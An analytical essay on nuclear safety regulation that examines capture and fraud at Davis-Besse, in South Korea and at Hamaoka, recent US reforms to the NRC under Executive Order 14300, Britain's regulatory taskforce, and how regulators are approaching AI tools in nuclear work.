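In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to an accident, as it had in 1977. In pressurised water reactors, the cooling water contains boric acid, and the control rods enter through metal nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. In early 2001 inspectors at another American plant found cracks running around such nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to break off and leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001.

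FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to delay inspecting the reactor's lid until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel beside one nozzle. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and the lining had started to bulge.

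The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within and also reports to Congress, published his findings that December. He concluded that sparing FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had been a major reason for the extension. He also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law allowed them to close one if they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the conclusion about cost and said staff had based their decision on safety.

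The delay saved the operator little compared with the eventual loss. At the profit margins in Hausman's study of plant sales, a reactor of Davis-Besse's size would earn about $19 million in the 47 days between the two dates. The plant then stayed closed for two years, at a cost of roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. A stricter regulator might have saved the operator money by requiring an inspection early enough to find the leak before it did so much damage. An inspection in December 2001 would have been too late to save the lid, because the corrosion had been going on for years.

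FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid. The company paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and paid $28 million to settle a criminal case in which it admitted that employees had made false statements. The NRC therefore granted the extension partly out of deference and partly because it had been deceived, and it's hard to know what its staff would have decided with accurate information.

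### Forged certificates in South Korea

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, runs all of South Korea's power reactors. In November 2012 the government announced that suppliers had forged quality certificates for more than 7,000 small parts, such as fuses and switches, and the company stopped two reactors to replace them. In a worse case that emerged in 2013, a testing company had altered the results of failed tests on cables that were supposed to carry control signals during an accident. Reactors closed again, and prosecutors charged about 100 people, including a former head of the operator.

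The forgeries went undetected because inspectors mostly checked paperwork. A fuse with a false certificate looks the same as one with a real certificate, and it may work normally until an earthquake or a burst of steam. Inspectors who see a certificate that looks valid have no reason to test the part again. An anonymous tip to the regulator, which had opened a channel for such reports, exposed the cable fraud.

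Single ownership made the problem larger. A supplier that won the trust of one purchasing department could sell to the whole national fleet, and the operator's retired managers often went to work for its suppliers. But single ownership also let one company search its records for the same parts at every plant.

### The seismic data at Hamaoka

After Fukushima, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and operators had to pass its review before restarting any reactor. Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, stands in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company closed the plant in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart one reactor in 2014 and another in 2015.

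The application depended on an estimate of the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it produced 20 simulated earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But its staff generated many sets of 20 and chose among them at least 105 times between 2012 and fiscal 2021, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. In at least three other cases, they first picked the wave they wanted and then found 19 others to make it look average.

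A made-up example shows how much the first method can achieve. Suppose that the strength of individual waves varies around the true average with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The average of 20 waves then has a standard deviation of

20% / √20 ≈ 4.5%.

If staff generate 100 sets and keep the lowest, its average will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true average, so the estimate will be about 11 percent too low. The second method has no such limit, because staff can start from any wave. In both cases, the 20 waves the regulator receives are consistent with one another, so an expert who studies only those 20 will find nothing wrong.

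The New Indian Express' *Japan scandal-hit nuclear plant operator head to resign* reports that the NRA accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity) in September 2023. Nobody has published a corrected figure, so the size of the underestimate is unknown, but even a small error could matter for the weakest equipment. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, identifies parts whose stress reached two-thirds of the permitted level in an older assessment at 800 gal. Those parts would reach the limit at 1,200 gal if stress rose in proportion to shaking, though CNIC notes that the relationship is not that simple.

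Whistleblowers inside Chubu raised concerns about the fraud in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA learned of the fraud only in February 2025, from an outside source. After NRA officials started asking questions that May, Chubu's staff collected or overwrote data for 69 cases so that they could defend those cases later, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、不正隠しか＝調査開始後にデータ上書き*.

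A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper conduct in at least 208, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee found that senior managers had encouraged staff to hide anything the NRA might question by scolding them over delays in the review, but it did not find that the managers had ordered the fraud. Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に* quotes one manager's complaint that the company wasn't trying hard enough. The employees had also convinced themselves that they were doing the right thing.

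Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that the work on the earthquake data was so specialised that it had escaped the company's internal oversight. Such specialised work also puts a regulator at a disadvantage, because the regulator has to decide which calculations to repeat and which to trust.

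### Which of the cases were capture

Fukushima comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The public interest can reasonably be defined as protection against a tsunami that the government's own seismologists considered possible. Regulators repeatedly chose weaker requirements than this protection called for, and the Diet's commission documented that the industry had lobbied for them to do so. It is less certain how much the lobbying mattered, because NISA also lacked expertise and belonged to a ministry that had its own reasons to favour nuclear power and might have protected the industry without much persuasion.

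At Davis-Besse, the NRC moved its deadline towards the date the owner wanted, and the owner lied to get the extension. One extension does not establish a pattern, and the better evidence of capture is the inspector general's finding that staff generally demanded too much proof before closing a plant, since such a habit would favour operators every time. But he did not show that the industry had created the habit, which could also come from fear of losing in court, so weak capture is possible here but unproven.

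The Korean case is mainly one of fraud. Suppliers, testers and some of the operator's own staff deceived the regulator so that they could sell or accept bad parts. There is little sign that they tried to change its rules. Retired managers from the operator moved to its suppliers, but this revolving door was between a customer and its contractors, so it corrupted the operator's checks more than the regulator's.

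Hamaoka was also a case of fraud. Chubu's staff clearly intended to get a lower estimate approved, and they succeeded. But there is no evidence that the NRA favoured the company. A captured regulator would have had good reason to settle the matter quietly, whereas the NRA suspended the review once it had the tip. Nuclear Engineering International reported that its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said publicly that he suspected a cover-up and "malicious intent".

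The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Barring regulatory staff from industry jobs can reduce capture, but it would not have exposed Chubu's waves. Exposing them would have required independent calculations, which even an honest regulator might not do.

### Whether the reforms worked

Japan's reform was the most ambitious. The NRA, which began work in 2012, is outside the economy ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. All operators had to apply again under stricter standards. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 have resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News, although owners chose to retire many of the others. In 2024 the NRA refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, which went further than anything NISA had done. It could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building at Tsuruga.

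But the new regulator accepted Chubu's false data for years. It did not repeat the company's calculations during the review, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes nuclear power. The article reports that Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, raised the issue there in November 2026. He cited the lawyers' finding that the people who falsified the data had feared such a check most, and that some of them would not have cheated if the NRA had been doing it. Yamanaka refused to introduce the checks, but said the NRA was considering requiring operators to make important data traceable.

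Traceable records would help, because a log of every simulation would have revealed the extra sets of waves. But operators would be keeping the logs, and Chubu overwrote data while under investigation. Even a few independent calculations could have been a strong deterrent. Suppose that the NRA had chosen three of the 225 suspect assessments at random, and that repeating a false one had an even chance of exposing it. With 208 of them false, the chance of catching at least one would have been about

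1 − (1 − 0.5 × 208/225)³ ≈ 84%.

The real chance of detection would have been lower, because the NRA would not have known in advance which assessments were suspect, and an honest recalculation might also have given a somewhat different answer. A company planning to cheat more than 200 times would still have had to consider the risk of being caught.

The penalties over Hamaoka were heavier for the company than for individuals. Chubu withdrew its restart screening applications in September 2026, which the NRA said was the first withdrawal because of misconduct, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. Chubu's president and chairman resigned. In November the company punished 13 people and asked two employees to resign, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. It penalised the former chairman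 by asking him to return half his pay for six months. The NRA had not yet imposed its own sanction by 1 December, when Japanese media reported that its staff had put the breach in the most serious of four categories, according to Zhang's (2026) Xinhua dispatch, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*.

After Davis-Besse, the NRC required regular inspections of reactor lids, and most owners of vulnerable plants replaced theirs. The NRC also began to consider each plant's safety culture, meaning how managers and staff treat safety, as part of its inspections. The replacement lid at Davis-Besse had cracked nozzles too, but workers found them in 2010 before the acid had done comparable damage, which is good evidence for the inspections. The inspector general's broader complaint was that NRC staff were reluctant to close a plant without absolute proof of danger, and the 2010 discovery doesn't show whether that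 has changed.

South Korea extended its regulator's powers to cover suppliers and testers, and restricted the jobs that retired managers could take. A fall in the number of forged certificates found since then could mean that suppliers had become either more honest or better at forgery. Retesting a random sample of installed parts would provide better evidence.

### One regulator or several

If any of three regulators can close a company's plant, the company must win over all three. A single regulator therefore looks easier to capture, and a company that captures it gets the decisions it wants across the whole country. Several regulators can also compare their findings, so an unusually lenient one will stand out.

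That advantage disappears if the regulators depend on the same information or the same politicians. Japan had two national bodies before 2011, and neither made TEPCO prepare for a tsunami of the height its own engineers had calculated. Hamaoka also had a second set of reviewers, an expert panel of Shizuoka prefecture, where the plant is located. The panel met in January 2024 to discuss the 1,200 gal estimate. According to the minutes, 静岡県 (2024), its job was to examine Chubu's explanation to the NRA and inform residents. That explanation was false from the start, so the fraud remained hidden for another year. Each body may also check less carefully because the other has already looked, as Sagan warned about extra guards. And if companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient.

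A single regulator is easier to watch than several, which can blame each other for a bad decision. Congress, journalists and the inspector general all knew who had let Davis-Besse keep running, and the inspector general and the chairman disagreed publicly. But outsiders can only watch a regulator effectively if they can see the reasons for its decisions. NISA was a single agency, yet most of its private dealings with TEPCO became known only after the accident.

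No study has compared nuclear industries that have one regulator with similar ones that have several, so these cases can only suggest which arrangement is safer. In both South Korea and Japan, an outside tip exposed the falsification after routine checks had failed. Whistleblowers at Chubu had reported the falsification there years earlier, but to managers who wanted the reactors restarted. A safe way for those employees to report directly to the NRA would have done more to expose that fraud than a second licensing body.

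## What happens when the government directs the regulator

A government that wants more reactors can also put pressure on its regulator. In the United States, one agency at first both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. A second act in 1954 let private companies build reactors and left the AEC to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), then the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*.

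### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Officials hurried to build reactors in the 1950s mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get there first, not because electricity was short. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Power companies were more cautious because early nuclear plants were sure to cost more than fossil-fuel ones. The AEC therefore offered them research help and free loans of fuel, and tried to keep its safety rules light enough not to deter them. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the new industry.

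AEC officials cared about safety, partly because a bad accident could have ended the programme. But they had little operating experience from which to judge which rules were essential, and because they were also responsible for promoting the industry, they had a reason to settle doubts in its favour.

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Its two-step licensing system let companies start building while safety questions were still open, as long as they answered them before the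 reactor ran.

This was the Fermi reactor. Its core partly melted in 1966, though that does not show that the committee had foreseen the cause. The permit is better evidence of how the AEC made decisions, because the agency both wanted the reactor and decided how much uncertainty was acceptable.

The AEC tried to separate its two jobs internally. It appointed a director of regulation in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to another site in 1963. Critics continued to attack its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants, and in 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal separation, which supporters of nuclear power also wanted by then. President Ford signed the separation into law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The job of developing nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Energy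 Department.

### What Executive Order 14300 requires

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), partly restores the older arrangement under the AEC. It makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission and requires the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not build or fund reactors. Congress had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

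Under the order, the NRC must set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC can pause a deadline only if the applicant causes the delay. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. If the cap covered 20,000 hours of review and a new safety question took another 5,000, the NRC would have to do the extra work without charging the applicant. The cap gives managers a reason to avoid wasting hours, but also to avoid pursuing a difficult question late in a review.

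Trump also ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with final versions due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The work involves 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC from two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The NRC had to consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, on the rules and its own reorganisation. Since February 2025, the White House budget office has also reviewed the rules of agencies that used to issue them independently.

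The order blames the NRC for the decline in reactor building. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. High costs and cheap gas also discouraged building, so these numbers can't show how much of the decline the regulator caused.

### How AI adds to the pressure

Trump's order names AI first among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the demand for power behind this. It cites a forecast that data centres would need 160 percent more power by 2030, and requests from AI companies for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra capacity by 2028.

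A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so faster licensing would do little to meet demand in 2028. The NRC reviewed a construction permit for TerraPower, a company with a new reactor design, in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). Saving nine months would shorten a 10- to 20-year project by 4 to 8 percent. Raising the output of existing reactors or reopening closed ones would be quicker, but both put more strain on old plants and create more work for their inspectors.

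Congress told the NRC to modernise its licensing in 2019 and again in 2024, so AI was not the original reason for the reforms. The order also mentions manufacturing, blackouts in Europe and dependence on geopolitical rivals. But AI has made the case seem more urgent, much as the race with the Soviet Union did in the 1950s. A deadline chosen to keep up with other countries is a poor guide to how long a safety review should take.

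### What has changed and what is still a proposal

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merging licensing and inspection teams | Completed by September 2026 |
| Cutting routine inspection hours by 38% | Approved March 2026 |
| Letting companies lead their own security drills | Approved April 2026, to replace NRC-led drills by 2028 |
| Reusing Energy and Defense Department data | Final rule, October 2026 |
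| Faster hearings | Final rule, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Narrower role for the safeguards committee | Due on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |
| Dropping ALARA | Proposed July 2026 |
| Rewriting the main licensing rules | Proposed July 2026 |
| Cutting nearly 200 more jobs | Proposed in the 2027 budget |

The merger created separate divisions for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each now handles both licensing and inspection. The NRC wanted a single group to be accountable for each project from the start. Inspectors can learn from the people who approved a design, but they may find it harder to criticise their own division's decision.

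The data rule could save companies from repeating tests on reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, objected that some of the data might be classified and that the two departments accept different levels of risk, FedScoop reported. The NRC responded by adding a passage confirming that its safety standards still apply. The passage is stricter than the executive order, under which the NRC would review only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed.

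The hearing rule sorts contested applications by complexity. The NRC expects the simplest cases to take under six months and the rest about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review (2026). Opponents must now name the legal requirement they think an application fails to meet. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have hurt opponents more. One would have limited who could represent them without a lawyer, and the other would have made them argue their whole case before knowing whether the case would get a hearing.

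The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the new rule limits the safeguards committee, which doubted the Fermi reactor, mainly to reviews that the law requires and to issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and would lose its power to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. It would probably still review a modern equivalent of the Fermi reactor, because the design would be new, but it might not review a slow problem in an ageing plant. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change.

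The proposed licensing rule is 553 pages long and covers subjects from emergency planning to plant siting, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, which would be after the president's deadline.

### Where the inspection hours go

The cut in inspections applies to reactors that are already running, so it could have effects sooner than the licensing changes. Staff had first proposed a reduction of about 40 percent. Before the decision, Nilsen reported in CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that the proposed cuts were 56 percent for emergency preparedness, 48 percent for security, 38 percent for radiation protection and 30 percent for reactor safety.

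The approved 38 percent cut includes savings from 2025 and the reduction in security inspections, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. Routine inspections recently took about 2,012 hours a year at each site, so a 38 percent cut from that level would leave about 1,250 hours.

The commissioners cut engineering inspections, in which specialists check that important equipment still matches its design, more than their staff had proposed. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each plant. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the staff proposed one 175-hour inspection a year, but the commissioners made it every three years at Nieh's request. That works out to about 58 hours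 a year, a cut of nearly four-fifths from the previous average. If a fault can appear at any time and the next inspection always finds it, the average time before it is found rises from six months under the staff's proposal to 18 months. Nieh argued that inspectors could check engineering work during other visits.

The commissioners were more cautious than the staff about another inspection, a team visit that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The staff wanted to abolish it, but the commissioners kept it and reduced it from every two years to every three, and from four inspectors to two. If each visit lasts as long as before, total inspector time still falls by two-thirds.

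Future changes may attract less attention. The commissioners decided that revisions to the inspection programme will normally no longer count as policy matters that need their vote. Staff can make these changes themselves and inform the commissioners in notes that the agency does not always publish.

### The case for the changes

The NRC's main argument is that its inspectors were spending many hours on subjects where they found little. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that companies had largely taken control of security, radiation protection and emergency planning. Unplanned shutdowns and workers' collective dose have both fallen since the current inspection programme began in 2000. If the operators have improved, some of the old inspections may no longer be worth the time they take.

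Faster licensing can save lives as well as money. At the death rates given earlier, opening a large reactor nine months sooner would prevent about 190 deaths if the reactor replaced average coal plants. Faster licensing would not prevent any of these deaths if construction finished no earlier.

There is already some evidence that reviews are faster. In *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (2026), Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said that a recent licence renewal had taken nearly half the time and cost that was normal two years earlier. She also said that the changes did not compromise safety. But the speed of a review does not show its quality, because reviewers could finish in half the time either by cutting wasted work or by no longer asking questions.

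TerraPower's review also weakens the case for the order. According to POWER, Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, cites it as evidence that reviews can be faster under the existing rules. She credits disciplined project management and clear communication between NRC staff and applicants, neither of which requires the president to direct the regulator.

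Supporters can also point out that the NRC still reviews every commercial application itself and that the basic dose limits would stay. However, according to Murray and Kaptur's letter, the July radiation proposal would let companies request higher dose limits for the public in some circumstances and average workers' doses over several years.

### What the critics fear

An inspection programme that finds little may still be useful, because managers who expect an inspector may fix problems before the visit. The staff who falsified earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant in Japan feared independent calculations more than any other check. Inspectors also still find faults. An NRC employee told CNN that they had found "stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant, though the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

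The effect of the cut depends on which hours the NRC removes. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a hidden fault, so that finding it takes ten years on average. If that chance fell in proportion to the hours, it would be 6.2 percent, and the average wait would be 16 years. The wait would hardly change if the NRC removed only hours that were unlikely to reveal the fault. The agency's review of past findings is evidence that it chose sensibly, but past findings cannot show what will happen once plant operators know inspectors are coming less often.

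Commissioner Bradley Crowell approved the staff's proposal but gave several warnings in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He noted that the NRC had last changed its engineering inspections in 2023 and had not yet properly reviewed the results. He opposed holding these inspections less than once a year without such a review, but his colleagues approved the change. He also recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting those already running. In their decision, issued by Herrera (2026) as *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners told staff to prepare inspectors for other work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing".

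Staff losses could make this harder to manage. Crowell told a Senate committee in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people. He also warned that the agency was meeting its fast schedules partly because it was reviewing applications almost one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. If six designs arrive together, the staff will have less time for each before the same deadline. Nieh presented the staff reductions as efficiencies and put the savings from the ADVANCE Act at 30 full-time posts in licensing and 40 in oversight.

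Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told CNN that reducing inspections was not "evil" in itself, but that the agency had to check whether it had done the right thing.

### How independent the NRC still is

Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Trump's orders had "essentially broken" the agency's independence. In June 2025 the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* cites a later statement, attributed to the DOGE official at the NRC, that he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" designs that the Energy Department had approved. A commissioner who could be dismissed at any time has a reason to avoid offending the president, even if the president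 never comments on a particular reactor.

The NRC has not done everything the White House wanted, however. It kept the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, which Trump's order had called flawed, and promised to continue independent reviews of designs from the Energy and Defense Departments. These decisions suggest that it has kept some independence. But when it made them, the agency still had many of the staff and habits it had built up over 50 years, and those habits may not last if pressure continues and experienced people leave.

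Macfarlane compared the situation to Fukushima. The two cases are only partly alike, because the best-documented pressure in Japan came from the power companies, while the clearest orders in the United States come from the president. The two kinds of pressure can also combine, since companies that fail to persuade a regulator can try to persuade the government that commands it.

Guerra and Khlaaf think AI companies are doing this. In their view, how much radiation risk a society should accept depends on what it gets in return, so the public should have a say. By treating AI as a matter of national survival, the government has given AI companies and the Defense Department, which want to move quickly, more influence over that decision. Some AI companies also invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*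 calls on the federal government to undo the changes.

Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is strongest on conflicts of interest. Under a pilot programme, the Energy Department can authorise test reactors outside its own laboratories without an NRC licence, and it has promised applicants a fast track to a commercial licence later. It therefore both promotes these reactors and decides whether they are safe, as the AEC once did. Guerra and Khlaaf are less convincing when they suggest that the department may lack expertise in radiation limits, since it has overseen radiation work at its own sites for decades. After they wrote, the NRC decided to keep the linear model, so their fear that the government would discard it has not come true so far.

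Some supporters of faster licensing also worry about the NRC's independence. Greenwald wants only technical experts to write and review the agency's regulations. That would exclude review by the White House budget office but could allow the 18-month target. She argues that companies need a trusted regulator to expand at home and sell reactors abroad.

### Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

Britain is also trying to build reactors faster. Its government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce published an interim report in August 2025 and its final report that November. It concluded that British regulation had become too fragmented and too cautious about small risks, and proposed a single commission to make the final decision when safety, environmental and planning bodies all have a say in the same project. The government accepted the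 recommendations in principle.

Britain's diagnosis resembles Trump's, but its remedy is a different kind of central control. One commission would settle disagreements among regulators, which could remove delays without letting ministers decide whether a particular reactor is safe. Its independence would depend on who appoints its members and whether ministers can remove them. A single commission would also make more of the decisions, so a government that gained control of it would have more power than it would from controlling any one of today's regulators.

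Some of the British changes need new laws, which gives Parliament a chance to amend them. The American order took effect without a vote in Congress, and a later president could reverse it in the same way. That makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes the rules less reliable for companies whose plants will run for 60 years. Both countries' reforms are too new to compare their effects on safety.

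### How long harm would take to appear

The absence of an accident since May 2025 is almost no evidence about the reforms. If the 95 American commercial reactors exactly met the NRC's goal of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no such accident in the 18 months after the order would be about 99 percent. If the order had immediately tripled the risk, it would still be about 96 percent. Even after ten years, the chances would be 91 percent with no change and 75 percent with triple the risk. The inspection cuts have also barely had time to take effect, since Morgan Lewis expected them to start with the next inspection cycle.

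Other measures would respond sooner:

| Measure | When harm could appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Departures and formal dissent among NRC staff | Months | Does not measure plant safety directly |
| Workers' doses | 1 to 2 years | Says little about accidents |
| Unplanned shutdowns and fires | A few years | Has many other causes |
| Near misses, weighted by risk | A few years | Depends on incomplete risk models |
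| Faults in newly licensed reactors | A decade or more | Comes too late to prevent copies |

Near misses are probably the best guide to accident risk, but they also take time to show a change. If there were normally ten serious ones a year, the yearly count would typically vary by about three through chance alone. A 50 percent rise would add five, which could easily be chance. Over three years, the same rise would add 15 to an expected 30. Chance would typically move that total by only about 5.5, so the rise would be hard to dismiss as luck.

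The reforms have made inspection findings a worse measure of plant safety. Inspectors will spend fewer hours on inspections, and the NRC has changed its test for which problems are serious enough to report, so it expects to document fewer minor ones. The number of findings could therefore fall even if plants got worse. Crowell asked staff to check how companies handle the problems that no longer appear in reports. Applying the old test to a random sample of those problems would also keep the new figures comparable with earlier ones.

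The commissioners ordered a review of the engineering inspections two years after the new programme begins, and an assessment of the combined effect of all the changes by about December 2028. They allowed staff to restore inspections after a "significant decline" in safety, but did not define that phrase. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for baseline figures and asked which results would lead it to restore an old requirement. Setting these in advance would make it harder to explain away bad results later.

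The NRC also gave up the chance of a better test by cutting inspections across the whole country at once. When some American reactors passed to new owners, Hausman could compare them with those that stayed with their utilities. After a national cut, no similar plants remain under the old programme. The NRC could have cut the hours first at a random half of the plants and compared their near misses with those at the other half for three years, though that would have delayed half of the savings.

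## What tests and reviews of AI in nuclear work show

The NRC has been giving its staff AI tools while speeding up its reviews and cutting inspection hours. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists two tools already in use. SimplifAI searches the agency's documents and generates text for licensing and inspection work, and Microsoft's Copilot helps with routine tasks. Such tools rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The agency was also preparing to test ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It says its staff do not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement.

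The NRC has been replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its publications since an executive order of 29 September 2026, as it explains in *Super Intelligence* (2026), but both terms refer to the same technology.

### Sorting uses by what an error could do

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does on its own. Engineers have time to find a serious mistake made by a tool that helps design a safety system, whereas an AI that controls a reactor may act before anyone can check its decision.

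| Use | What an error could do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Waste time or miss an old warning | In use at the NRC; the owner of Diablo Canyon announced a tool in 2024 |
| Drafting or reviewing licence papers | Leave a hazard out of the safety analysis | Demonstrations, and NRC plans for its own reviews |
| Predicting equipment faults | Miss a failing part or cause a needless shutdown | Constellation has tested tools at its plants |
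| Advising operators | Lead a crew to take the wrong action | Prototypes and exercises |
| Controlling a reactor | Damage the core if nothing else stops it | Research |

Even a search tool can affect safety. Before Three Mile Island, the written warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators who needed it, and a search that missed such a memo would also leave operators unwarned.

The best-known case at a named plant is Diablo Canyon in California, where the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced in 2024 that it was installing a document-search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Constellation, which runs the largest fleet of American reactors, signed a long-term agreement for forecasting software from Blue Wave AI Labs. Tests at Constellation's plants began in 2022. A reactor's sensors slowly lose accuracy, and if enough of them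 fail, the reactor has to reduce power or stop, which can cost millions of dollars a day. Software that predicts these failures could save a lot of money.

The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists talks by Constellation, Duke Energy and Southern about their work with AI, but the titles don't show which plants rely on the tools. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR found only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly for safety-related functions.

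### What the regulators advise

The three regulators want companies to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it might fail. They suggest that a company wanting AI in a control room start with the existing standards for control rooms and safety software. The company should then identify where AI does not fit them and cover the gaps, for example with conventional equipment.

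They also acknowledge that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is a problem for probabilistic risk assessment, because a fault tree needs a probability for every part. A cautious analyst could assume the AI always fails and calculate whether the rest of the plant would still be safe enough. If so, the missing probability matters much less.

Some uses of AI may be worth the uncertainty. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Having an AI-controlled machine do this work could reduce the workers' radiation doses. If the machine is unlikely to damage the container, the benefit may clearly outweigh the risk.

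### Gaps in the NRC's guidance

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, in which the agency describes acceptable ways to comply. For each guide, the institute asked whether AI could fall within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it would help someone evaluate AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides.

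The largest group of guides covers routine testing and monitoring and is written on the assumption that people do this work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Others are written for a staffed control room and describe how to keep its air clean and its radiation low. At a plant that ran itself, these guides might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead. Companies may also want to use language models to track radiation rules and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals can do some of these tasks.

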